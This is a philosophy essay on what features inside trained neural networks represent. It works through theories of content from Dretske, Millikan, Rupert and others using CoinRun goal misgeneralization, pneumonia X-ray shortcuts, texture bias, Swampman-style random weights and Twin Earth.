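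Dretske relies instead on the test with rust and air. If the child doesn't treat them as water, then the child hadn't become sensitive to the properties that carry information about oxygen. The same test works for many other pairs of properties. One presents a case with only the first property, then a case with only the second, and sees which gets the response.

This test requires cases where each property occurs without the other. Only half of it is possible for water and oxygen, because some things contain oxygen but no water, while all water contains oxygen. Neither half is possible for triangles with three equal sides and triangles with three equal angles, because they are the same triangles.

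The test also assumes that the test cases don't differ in other relevant ways. Rust is a reddish solid and air is invisible, so a child who had merely learned to respond to clear liquids would pass. Vodka would be a better test because it is also a clear liquid. The test can only rule out candidates that somebody has thought of. It also assumes that the learner doesn't change during testing, which is a safer assumption for a network with fixed weights than for a child, who may learn from the test itself.

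Rust and air are not part of the child's training, which raises a doubt about whether training fixes the content at all. Dretske says the child's concept depends on which properties of the signals caused the response. This was already a fact about the child during the lessons, and the response to rust only provides evidence of it. Alternatively, the responses to rust and air may be part of what makes the child's concept a concept of water, but then it is hard to see why a response to a fox shouldn't count as well.

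The former reading fits Dretske's words better. On that reading, training can fix content, but the training data alone can't, because content also depends on how the learner came to process the data. Two learners could therefore acquire different concepts from identical data.

A tiny network is enough to see how. Suppose that a unit's activation is ux₁ + vx₂. The input x₁ is 1 if there is a coin in the picture and 0 if there isn't, while x₂ is 2 if there is a wall and 0 if there isn't. Every training picture has both or neither, and the activation should be 1 for both and 0 for neither. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so v changes twice as fast as u. If both weights start at 0, training ends when

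$$u + 2v = 1 \quad \text{with} \quad v = 2u, \quad \text{so} \quad u = 0.2, \; v = 0.4$$

A wall without a coin now gives an activation of 0.8, and a coin without a wall gives 0.2. If the coin weight u had started at 1 and the wall weight v at 0, the unit would have made no errors, so training would have left it responding only to coins. Both versions fit the training data perfectly. Which one results depends on the starting weights and on which property has the larger input value. Engineers call a learner's tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well its inductive bias.

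### A coin at the end of the level

The coin and the wall come from a real experiment. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a program generates the levels. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach the only reward, a coin at the far right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this game. Each agent was a network that received the picture on the screen and chose the character's next move. Reinforcement learning adjusted the network's weights to make moves that led to reward more likely. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places that the character could reach. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally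 ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would have hit an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it somewhat less often than this baseline implied. *CoinRun* (2023), a later test, reports that its agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, against 55.50% for the baseline. This difference may come only from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so it is weak evidence that the coin itself had any influence.

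A few training cases in which the properties didn't coincide made a large difference. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin much less often when it was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to make an agent go for coins anywhere, including places where it had never seen one. A little variation isn't always enough. In a maze game with cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

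The agents ignored the coin, but they could have been responding to either the right-hand end of the level or the wall, since these also coincided in training. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The agent also had a critic, a component trained to estimate how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was touching the wall and fell once it had passed through. In 950 test images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimates. So the part of the system that chose the moves had come to depend on direction and the critic on the wall, although both had learned from the same levels.

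These agents were small, and the experiments measured their behaviour and the critic's estimates but did not isolate any single feature. We can still suppose that the critic has a feature E that is active near the end wall and raises the estimate of reward. When E is active at a wall with no coin beside it, has it misrepresented anything?

One can argue that E misrepresents when it is active at an empty wall. Training kept the connection from E to the estimate because there was a coin beside the wall. By Shea's test, E's correlation with the wall helped to explain success only because the wall correlated with the coin. E would then represent that the coin is near, which is false when the wall has no coin beside it.

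However, nothing about the coin ever affected E, so Neander's argument about frogs applies here. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, which are often food. It can't detect nutritional value, and evolution can't have selected it for a sensitivity it never had. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Neander therefore says that the frog represents something small, dark and moving. By the same reasoning, E represents the wall, and does so correctly. The system can still make an error even if E doesn't. The critic's final estimate would be wrong, because training adjusts it to match future reward and no coin is coming.

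On Dretske's definition, a signal carries information only about something that was uncertain beforehand. In training the coin was always to the right, as fixed as the spring in the voltmeter, so no state of the agent could carry the information that it was there. An agent that simply keeps going right may have no state that represents where the coin is. In that case, it failed on the test levels because a condition it relied on no longer held, without falsely representing the coin's position.

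### Pneumonia and the hospital

In CoinRun, the experimenters deliberately made the coincidence perfect. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a partial one that arose from how hospitals work. They had 112,120 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% for Mount Sinai, 1.2% for the NIH and 1.0% for Indiana.

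Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen picture with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on pictures from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new pictures from those two hospitals but only 0.815 on pictures from Indiana.

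Much of the 0.931 could have come from recognising the hospital. Given the pneumonia rates and the sizes of the two test sets, about 92% of the test pictures with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of those without it did. Suppose a rule gave every Mount Sinai picture the same high score and every other picture the same low score. Of all pairs of one picture with pneumonia and one without, it would rank 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.74 correctly. Another quarter would be ties, which count half and add 0.12. The total is 0.86, and Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for such a rule.

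The network had also learned something about lungs. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai pictures alone, where recognising the hospital can't help, and 0.733 on NIH pictures alone. Its Indiana score of 0.815 is no worse than these. So the score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 because recognising the hospital helped only when the test mixed the two hospitals, not because the network got worse at finding pneumonia.

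To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
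| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did at the same hospitals. The scores in Indiana are less certain, because only 39 pictures there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced set and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the set in the top row. The rise in the middle column is much stronger evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

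The X-rays contained many cues to the hospital they came from. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One cue was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image, which often looked different at different sites. But most regions of an NIH X-ray were enough on their own to identify its source.

Suppose the pneumonia network contains a feature H that is active for every Mount Sinai picture and no NIH picture. The probability of pneumonia is 10% across the two hospitals together, but 34% when H is active. If useful correlations determine content, H might represent pneumonia, because its correlation with pneumonia is why training connected H to the score. H would then misrepresent about two in three Mount Sinai patients as having pneumonia, even in the training data.

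It seems better to say that H correctly represents the hospital and that the network uses this as evidence about the disease, much as a doctor might use the fact that a ward takes very ill patients. Within Mount Sinai, H is active for the sick and the healthy alike, so once the hospital is known, H provides no further information about whether a patient has the disease. A feature that detects wolves imperfectly is different, because it still responds more to wolves than to huskies among pictures from the same place.

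This doesn't settle exactly what H represents. Within Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments apart every time. Hospital, scanner and image processing therefore coincide as well. If a similar scanner in Indiana activated H, the activation would be an error if H represents Mount Sinai, but not if it represents the scanner.

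Zech and colleagues also discuss a shortcut that testing at other hospitals might not reveal. (A shortcut is a property that coincides with the intended one in training and that the network learns to use instead.) Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many pictures of collapsed lungs also show a tube. A network might learn to detect the tube. This could work at most hospitals, since they treat the condition the same way, but it would fail for patients who don't have a tube yet, and they need the diagnosis most.

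A lower score does not always reveal a shortcut either. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, 2024) tested a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution that covered a longer period. A shortcut could cause such a drop, but so could a change in the patients or the disease. Identifying the cause requires an experiment that varies the suspected property, as the one with five sets of patients did.

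### Shape against texture

In ordinary photographs, a cat's shape and fur appear together, so the training pictures don't determine which of the two a network should use. For some years many researchers believed that convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, had an inherent bias towards texture. Some of the evidence came from pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A network that classified this picture as an elephant was relying on texture.

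Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They think that making a network choose between conflicting cues confounds the result, so they instead suppressed shape, texture or colour in a controlled way and compared how well networks and people performed. They found that the networks relied mainly on local shape, and that newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance considerably.

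The tiny network with the coin and the wall shows why the two methods can disagree. Suppose texture contributes 0.55 to a unit's activation and shape contributes 0.45. Whenever texture and shape conflict, the unit's response follows texture, so it looks like a pure texture detector. Suppressing texture lowers the activation to 0.45 and suppressing shape lowers it to 0.55, which shows that the unit depends on both almost equally. Dretske's test has the same weakness if one records only whether the learner responds, not how strongly.

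Burgert and colleagues also found that networks for ordinary photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images on texture. If that is right, what a convolutional network represents when shape and texture coincide depends on the kind of pictures and on how engineers trained it. The roadside detector that learned a game engine's texture is poor evidence of a general preference for texture, because a single texture was an unusually reliable sign in its training pictures.

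### Whether there is always an answer

Some philosophers think that in cases like these nothing settles the content. For goals, there is a version of this thought in the mathematics that Langosco and colleagues use. They treat an agent's goal as something to infer from the path τ that it takes. Let R₁ be the goal of getting the coin and R₂ the goal of reaching the end of the level. Then

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid \tau)}{P(R_2 \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(\tau \mid R_1)}{P(\tau \mid R_2)} \times \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

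On the training levels, both goals lead to the same paths, so the first fraction on the right is 1, and watching the agent on any number of these levels leaves the odds between the goals unchanged. A single path that passes the coin on a test level changes the odds. Langosco and colleagues admit that a useful starting probability for each goal is generally hard to define.

This argument is about evidence, so someone could accept it and still insist that the agent had one goal all along. Daniel Dennett's view goes further. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021), Millikan discusses her disagreement with him and attributes to him the view that there is always some freedom in interpreting purposes, including nature's. If a feature's content depends on what training selected it for, and there is freedom in interpreting what that was, the content will be indeterminate to the same extent. According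 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett doesn't regard this as a problem. A more recent defence by Bergman compares the indeterminacy of the frog's state to ordinary vagueness and explains why philosophers have argued about the frog for decades without agreeing.

Artiga finds this unattractive because scientists may disagree about whether a dragonfly's neurons represent prey or a small target, but they are reluctant to say there is no answer. The argument has some force for dragonflies, because biologists have long described their neurons by what they detect. It is weaker for networks, because researchers often choose a name for a feature after looking at the inputs that activate it most, and two researchers could easily choose different names.

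One could avoid choosing between the candidates by including them all. Nicholas Agar holds that the frog represents small, dark, moving food. A similar content for feature E would be "a coin beside the end wall". But E would then be wrong whenever it responded to a coin away from the wall or to the wall without a coin, so its response to a coin elsewhere would count as an error even if E had learned to respond to coins alone. Artiga objects more generally that such contents grow without limit, because a dragonfly's prey is also black, not poisonous and good for its fitness. They end up unlike anything that scientists or ordinary speakers would say.

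Manolo Martínez proposes that the frog represents the natural kind that explains why the properties usually occur together, which is roughly the fly. This is appealing for frogs, since flies are small, dark and nutritious because of what they are. In CoinRun, however, the coin and the wall go together because a program put them there, and nobody thinks that E represents the program. At Mount Sinai, the coincidence arose partly because many pictures came from patients too ill to walk to the radiology department. The proposal works where nature produced the coincidence, but most coincidences in datasets have some other origin.

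The indeterminacy is probably real but smaller than the training data alone would suggest. If causal sensitivity is the standard, testing the critic with and without a coin gives strong evidence against "coin", but leaves "end wall", "tall wall that faces left" and similar descriptions. There may be no exact answer about which of these is right. The choice between the coin and the wall is more substantial, because the two imply different verdicts on every test level, and the theories of content disagree about which is correct.

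### What the makers meant

The makers of CoinRun agents wanted them to get the coin, and this intention might settle what the agents' features represent. Feser (2010) describes how Dretske treats a faulty doorbell that rings when nobody has pressed the button. We still take the ring to mean that someone is at the button, because we installed the bell to signal that. The designers' intention is a good guide to what a system's final output means. A network that gives a healthy patient a high score for pneumonia is wrong, whatever property led to the score.

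It is less clear that the makers' intention determines what the agent's internal features represent. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective from the behavioural objective, which is the one the agent appears to pursue. They can therefore say that the agent failed by its makers' standard without saying that any of its internal states was false. An explanation of why the agent went through the permeable wall has to mention its tendency to move right. Saying that a feature represented the coin because the makers cared about coins would add nothing to that explanation.

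The training signal may be a better basis for fixing content than the designers' intention. When a fox appears at the cat door, what training would have done depends on which label somebody would have chosen. In CoinRun, however, the game's code rewards touching the coin wherever it is. So there is a definite fact about which behaviour training would have corrected, and the results for agents trained with 2% random coins confirm it. Someone who thinks that content depends on what training would have corrected can therefore say that the original agents had features that misrepresented the coin's position, without appealing to anyone's intentions. But these features would then represent a coin to which they had never been sensitive.

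Even a reward written in code can leave open which property the agent should pursue. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training game contained no gems and no red lines, so its reward didn't determine which choice was correct. They call the agent's choice a failure only on the condition that it was meant to collect lines. If its designers had wanted it to collect yellow things, the same choice would have been a success.

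Labels have a different weakness because they record what a person or program wrote down, which may only coincide with the intended property. Zech and colleagues labelled 405 of Mount Sinai's radiology reports by hand and trained a program on them to label the rest. A picture counted as positive if its report explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the NIH or Indiana pictures. This may account for part of the difference between 34.2% and 1.2%. A feature that was active for Mount Sinai pictures would then predict a labelling policy as well as a disease. If the labels fix what the pneumonia score means, the score is partly about what radiologists write. If it is about pneumonia itself, that is because its makers intended it to be, and this explanation doesn't extend to H, because they intended nothing about it.

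## Present dispositions, deployment and the wider world

When a fox reaches the cat door, the network's response depends only on its present weights and the picture. An engineer who had both could predict every activation without knowing anything about the training pictures, their labels or the makers' intentions. It may therefore seem odd for this history to determine whether an activation is right or wrong.

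### A network that nobody trained

The best-known argument about this concerns Swampman, a creature the American philosopher Donald Davidson invented in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson, whose own theory of content was historical, concluded that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and that the sounds he makes mean nothing. Many people find this hard to accept.

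Landau and Keren raise the example in connection with AI systems because language models never evolved, so it would be hard to assign them any content on a theory that relied only on evolution. Most networks do have a training history, but we can imagine one that doesn't. Suppose a faulty disk fills a file with random bits that happen to match the cat door's trained weights exactly. Somebody installs the file in another door by mistake, and unit 7 in that door responds to dogs and foxes just as the trained unit does.

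For a network with a million weights of 16 bits each, the probability of such a match is 1 in 2^16,000,000. But for a tiny edge detector with two weights, 1 and −1, stored in 8 bits each, it is 1 in 65,536. An ordinary computer could draw that many random pairs in well under a second, so chance duplicates of very simple features are quite possible in practice.

If training had produced different weights, a copy of the trained file would have had them too, but the random file would have been the same whatever the training pictures showed. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, draws this distinction for animals, arguing that a dog must be born of other dogs and that being just like one isn't enough. Someone who ties content to history can therefore say that a copy keeps the trained file's content and that the random file lacks it. But if somebody had found the random file by generating billions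 of files, testing them and keeping the one that sorted animals best, its success would explain why it was at the door, and it could have an acquired function.

### What defenders of history can say

Karen Neander blames our reaction to Swampman on habit. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye is a product of selection, so we automatically assume that Swampman's eyes are for seeing. The assumption is reasonable everywhere except in stories like this one. We can easily make the same mistake about the random file, because nearly every useful set of weights anyone has come across was a product of training.

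Millikan's argument is about which groups a science can generalise about. She defines a real kind as a group whose members resemble one another for a reason, so you can learn about most of them by examining a few. Samples of gold resemble one another because of their inner constitution. Humans, whose genes differ, resemble one another mainly because they copy their genes from a common stock and face similar pressures. Swampman shares a constitution with Davidson but no ancestry with anyone, so human psychology doesn't cover him, and nothing determines whether his brain is working properly. Millikan says that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking. She concludes that he thinks neither truly nor falsely.

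Her argument works better for networks trained separately than for copies of a single file. The copies are identical bit for bit, which is enough to explain why we can learn about one by studying another, and we could learn just as much from the random file. Two networks that learned from the same pictures but began with different random weights are more like two members of a species. Their weights differ throughout, and if both have a dog detector, the explanation lies in their training. A generalisation about what such networks tend to develop would cover both, but it would give no reason to expect anything of a random file.

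Millikan and Neander also compare content with water. Water can't be anything other than H₂O, though in 1700 it was natural to think it could. Perhaps a Swampman with beliefs is impossible in the same way. David Papineau, in a reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, takes the theory to be about what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman with beliefs wouldn't refute it. Some critics answer that cases like Swampman's do occur. The randomly drawn edge detector is a plausible example, so Papineau's reply is less secure for simple networks than for people.

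The idea that Swampman's states have content is appealing partly because we imagine him as conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that already looks like content. Few people would say this of unit 7. *Why Swampman would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* objects that the thought experiment overlooks Swampman's sudden creation in a different place from Davidson. That objection has little force against the random file, because the file would work the same on any machine.

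Denying content to the random file seems a fairly small loss. We could still predict everything the file does, and would only have to stop calling its response to the fox a mistake, which it isn't obvious that it was. Shea's position, as Landau and Keren report it, makes the loss smaller still. Shea accepts that a new Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks Swampman would acquire some by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. A network with fixed weights can't learn in this way, though people might keep using it because it works.

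### Which possibilities are near

A theory can allow Swampman to have thoughts if it bases their content on what he would do instead of what he has done. Jesse Prinz proposed such a theory for concepts. Artiga (2012), in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, explains that it requires a concept to covary with what it represents across nearby possible worlds, which are ways the whole world could have been that differ little from how it is. A concept of dogs is one that dogs would cause in all the nearby worlds where the thinker has it. Swampman's brain would respond to dogs just as Davidson's would, so on this condition alone his thoughts could be about dogs.

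But something that merely looked like a dog would also cause the concept. Prinz therefore adds that the concept must represent whatever originally caused it, which he calls its incipient cause. Artiga points out that Swampman's concepts then lose the content they had gained, because they have no such cause. The added condition is an even bigger problem for a trained unit. Before training, unit 7's weights are random, and the first picture to activate it may well show a cat. In that case nothing meets both conditions, because cats don't activate the trained unit and dogs weren't its first cause.

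Suppose we drop the condition about first causes, hold the weights fixed and vary only the visitors. Foxes live in the garden, so a visit from a fox is a near possibility, and unit 7 therefore represents a dog or a fox. We could call that possibility remote, but we would need a reason that didn't assume that unit 7 is about dogs.

We might instead let the training vary. Suppose the makers had collected thousands of labelled fox pictures, but an unlikely disk failure destroyed them, and that in most nearby worlds the disk worked and unit 7 learned to ignore foxes. Prinz's condition then implies that the actual unit represents only dogs, although it responds to every fox. Artiga has a similar example about a man who can't tell oranges from tangerines because of a freak accident in childhood. In most nearby worlds he had no accident and his concept responds only to oranges, so the theory implies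 that his actual concept means "orange", which seems wrong. Prinz could reply that the man has a different concept in those worlds, but he can't tell the concepts apart by their content without assuming what the theory is supposed to explain.

Even with fixed weights, nearness depends on how one measures it. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss a network that people use to detect stop signs. Adding a few bits of coloured tape to a sign, or changing the pixels in ways that no human eye could notice, can make such a network fail. A calculation shows how. Suppose that a unit multiplies each of 10,000 brightness values by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. Changing every brightness by 0.01 in the most harmful direction lowers the total by

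$$10{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 = 5$$

which would reduce an activation of 2 to zero. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05. Measured by pixels, the two altered pictures are equally close to the original. Measured by what is likely to happen in a garden, only the randomly altered one is close.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that such a network may be disposed to respond to some complicated property that most pictures of stop signs in the training set happened to share, rather than to stop signs themselves. This seems too strong if a disposition can have exceptions, as most do. A fragile glass is still fragile when packed in foam. But deciding which exceptions to ignore is another way of deciding which circumstances count as near.

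Artiga's most general objection is that facts about what would happen need a basis in the actual world. He suggests that monarch butterflies would cause my concept of monarchs in nearby worlds because the concept is about monarchs, so the theory explains things in the wrong order. This objection doesn't seem to apply to networks, because the weights and the pixels determine what unit 7 would do with any picture, and one can calculate the result without mentioning what the unit is about.

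### The kind with the strongest connection

Statistical theories use a record of what actually happened. Robert Rupert's best test theory, from 1999, applies to mental symbols for natural kinds, such as gold or dogs. On this theory, a symbol refers to the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it, meaning that they cause it in the largest share of encounters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a creature that meets members of three kinds. Kind K₁ causes a symbol on four of six occasions, K₂ on three of three and K₃ on one of four. The symbol refers to K₂, even though K₁ has caused it more often.

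Rupert therefore compares P(state | kind) across kinds, whereas Dretske's definition uses P(kind | state). This removes one difficulty with choosing a population, because Rupert's measure doesn't depend on how common each kind is. Feature A fires for 95% of wolves and 5% of huskies, whether half the pictures show wolves or only 1% do. On Rupert's test it refers to wolves in both settings, even though most of its firings are on huskies when only 1% of the pictures show wolves.

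The test gives a stranger result for unit 7. Suppose that 100 dogs, 97 cats and 3 foxes have come to the door, and that the unit responded to 97 of the dogs (the other three were black dogs at night), none of the cats and all of the foxes. The response rate is 3/3 for foxes and 97/100 for dogs, so the test implies that unit 7 refers to foxes. Adding 5,000 training pictures of dogs, all of which activated the unit, doesn't change the result, because the rate for dogs is then 5,097/5,100, which is still below 1.

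One could object that three foxes are too few to show much. A standard correction adds one success and one failure to each record, which gives 98/102 = 0.96 for dogs and 4/5 = 0.80 for foxes, so unit 7 now refers to dogs. But if 300 foxes had appeared and all had activated the unit, they would score 301/302, and it would refer to foxes again. The correction also changes the theory. Rupert's test has the advantage of ignoring merely possible causes, such as an electrode that nobody ever inserts. If three foxes are too few, however, the record is only evidence of how foxes would affect the unit in general, and content depends on dispositions again.

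Marius Usher's 2001 statistical theory compares candidate contents by mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty. At the cat door, half the visitors are dogs, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a visitor is a dog. Unit 7 is active for 97 dogs and 3 other animals, and inactive for 3 dogs and 97 others. Knowing whether the unit is active leaves 0.19 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.81 bits about dogs. It carries only about 0.015 bits about foxes, mostly because few foxes come. But it carries 0.90 bits about whether the visitor is either a dog or a fox, as opposed to any other animal.

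To keep the content "dog", we would have to exclude "dog or fox" as a candidate. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds might do this, but it would still allow "canid", because the family Canidae, which includes both dogs and foxes, is as natural a group as either. "Canid" also scores 0.90, because it covers the same animals as "dog or fox" among the visitors to this door.

These figures also change with the neighbourhood. On a street with many more foxes than dogs, unit 7 would carry more information about foxes. In the training pictures, which showed no foxes, it would carry a full bit about dogs and the same amount about canids. Statistical theories therefore have the reference-class problem, though Rupert's version avoids the part that comes from the proportions of different kinds. It is also unclear whether a copied network's record begins with the original's training or with the copy's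 own first visitor. A chance duplicate has no record until its first visitor arrives.

### The same network in a hen house

A column of mercury in a glass tube responds to both temperature and atmospheric pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can use it as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge. If the mercury in a barometer 760 millimetres tall warms by 10 degrees, it expands by about 1.4 millimetres, and a small increase in pressure would raise it by the same amount. Whether the rise indicates warming or higher pressure depends partly on which quantity the user keeps steady or corrects for.

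People can also put a classifier to a new purpose. Suppose a farmer who keeps no dogs installs the cat door's network in a hen house, without changing its weights, and connects an alarm to the score for "dog". The alarm now means that there is a fox. If a neighbour's dog wanders in and sets it off, that is a false alarm, even though the makers trained the network to detect dogs.

The alarm means what the farmer uses it to mean, which philosophers call derived meaning. A percent sign or a red octagon at a junction has derived meaning because people have agreed on what it stands for. Causal theories of content were meant to explain underived meaning, which a thought has without anyone's agreement. If the farmer's purpose also gave unit 7 its content, that content would be derived and would not help explain how a state could be about something by itself.

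Suppose that the farmer and the owner of a cat door share a camera and both receive the output of one running network. A dog appears, and unit 7 becomes active once. The farmer's alarm is false, while the cat door correctly stays shut. This makes sense if the unit's meanings come from its users, just as one flag can be a signal to one person and a decoration to another. But if both contents belonged to unit 7 itself, a single activation would be both true and false.

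The proposal about deployment functions is an intermediate position. People decide what the system is for, and the way it works determines how each part contributes. Unit 7 sets off the alarm when a fox appears, and this is a fact about the network even though the farmer has never heard of the unit. The unit's content therefore depends only partly on people's purposes, but it still changes when the farmer sells the network, even if the network keeps running without interruption.

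When unit 7 activates, the later layers raise the score for "dog", and they still do so in the hen house because their weights haven't changed. Someone who thinks a feature's content depends on how later layers use it therefore has no reason to say that the move changed unit 7's content.

Cummins, who raised the problem about furms and murms, also developed a theory of functions that fits such inquiries. On his account, a part's function is its contribution to the ability of the whole system being analysed. An engineer studying how the hen-house alarm detects foxes would therefore give unit 7 a different function from an engineer studying the cat door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics doubt this approach can explain malfunction by itself. For unit 7, it would at least need a further criterion to determine which of the two analyses makes the response to a fox an error.

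### Two networks beside one lake

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example suggests that content depends on surroundings that the thinker and everyone nearby may know nothing about. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and lakes is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. When people on Earth say "water" they refer to H₂O, and when their counterparts say it they refer to XYZ, even if everything inside their heads is the same. Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the counterparts couldn't really be exact duplicates, but this problem doesn't arise for a file of weights, which contains no water.

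Suppose engineers on Earth train a network on photographs and it develops a feature W for water. Engineers on Twin Earth do the same. The photographs match pixel for pixel and the starting weights are equal, so the two trained networks are identical. Someone then moves the Earth network to Twin Earth and sets it up next to the local one, beside a lake of XYZ. W becomes active in both. If content depends on the substance in the training photographs, W misrepresents the lake in the imported network but represents it correctly in the local one.

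On a dispositional account, the two features have the same content, since the same things would activate both. If the present surroundings fix content, both are right, and the imported feature's content changed on arrival, though nothing changed inside the machine. Such a change seems too sudden. This view would also make some errors impossible to describe, because moving a network to a place full of look-alikes would make its mistaken classifications correct. Whether content could change slowly after such a move is a separate question.

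Millikan discusses a similar case in which somebody secretly swaps Putnam with his twin. His past connects his thoughts of water and of his wife with one planet, while his present dispositions connect them with the other. Millikan thinks the question of what his thoughts refer to is more than a question about words. In her view, dispositions can't even narrow down what a thought refers to, so history has to do it. She contrasts this with William James's story of campers arguing over whether they had gone round a squirrel that kept to the far side of a tree, always facing them. They had been to its north, east, south and west but never behind it, so the answer depended only on what they meant by "going round".

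Jade is a more realistic case. It comprises two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once could not tell apart chemically. Suppose a network was trained on photographs of jadeite carvings and now classifies nephrite carvings. If its makers labelled the photographs "jade", its answers seem right, but if they wrote "jadeite" and meant that mineral specifically, the same answers are wrong. The stones in the training set were the same in both cases, so the causal history that matters for the output must include how the labellers used their words as well as what was photographed.

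### Content from labels and communities

Labels are central to Cappelen and Dever's account. As externalists, they think content depends partly on a system's relations to its surroundings and to other speakers. In their view, looking for content in the weights is like examining banknotes under a microscope to find out what makes them valuable. An ordinary program prints "5009 is a prime number" because its code tries to divide 5009 by smaller numbers and fails. The calculations inside a neural network rarely offer such a clear explanation, but neither do the neurons of a person who talks about prime numbers.

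Cappelen and Dever adapt the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names. On that account, somebody first attaches a name to a thing, as parents name a baby. Other people pick the name up, intending to use it for the same thing, so a speaker at the end of a long chain can refer to Richard Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him. Because a network has no such intentions, Cappelen and Dever propose that its training plays a similar role. In their example, the output of SmartCredit, an imaginary network that rates loan applicants, expresses high risk because its makers scored its answers against cases labelled "high risk".

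Mislabelled and invented training examples make it harder to say what an output stands for. Suppose that a programmer called Pat labels thousands of past borrowers and wrongly marks three of them, A, B and C, as high risk. The output might mean "high risk, or one of A, B and C" if it stands for whatever the cases labelled high risk actually have in common, but it means "high risk" if it stands for what Pat intended. Pat may also invent some borrowers to enlarge the set. Their labels can only reflect Pat's opinion, because there is no fact about whether an invented person would have repaid a loan.

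The choice of loss function could also matter. Suppose a model gives a risky applicant a 0.001 probability of being high risk, when even 0.01 would have been far too low. The logarithmic loss is 50% greater at 0.001 than at 0.01, but the squared-error loss is less than 2% greater. The two losses therefore encourage different patterns of error. Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit is often badly wrong about bitcoin speculators. One way of completing their theory might then give SmartCredit's output the content "high risk", and another might give it the content "a bitcoin speculator, or anyone else who is high risk".

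Cappelen and Dever recommend choosing the interpretation that gives us, the interpreters, the most knowledge. If bitcoin speculators are common among the applicants, the longer reading makes more of the network's outputs true. If they are rare, or the bank never lends to them anyway, "high risk" is more useful. This is a sensible way to read a credit score, but as an answer to the disjunction problem it has a drawback, because it relies on people who already have thoughts and interests. The drawback is acceptable for Cappelen and Dever, who want to explain how we should interpret AI systems, not how the first thoughts arose. They also concentrate on outputs and leave internal states like unit 7 for later.

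Several of their examples concern what happens after training. In one, someone trains a duck recogniser in Oslo and emails it to Austin, and the question is whether the copy's outputs are still about ducks. In another, a program takes a network that recognises Pacific black ducks and adjusts its weights, using only a description of an eider's colouring, until the network reliably picks out eiders, though it has never learned from a picture of one. They think it plausible that many such questions have no answer yet, and that the answers will depend on decisions speakers make as they get used to these systems. That is believable for outputs, since communities do decide what words mean, but it is less convincing for unit 7, because no community talks about it.

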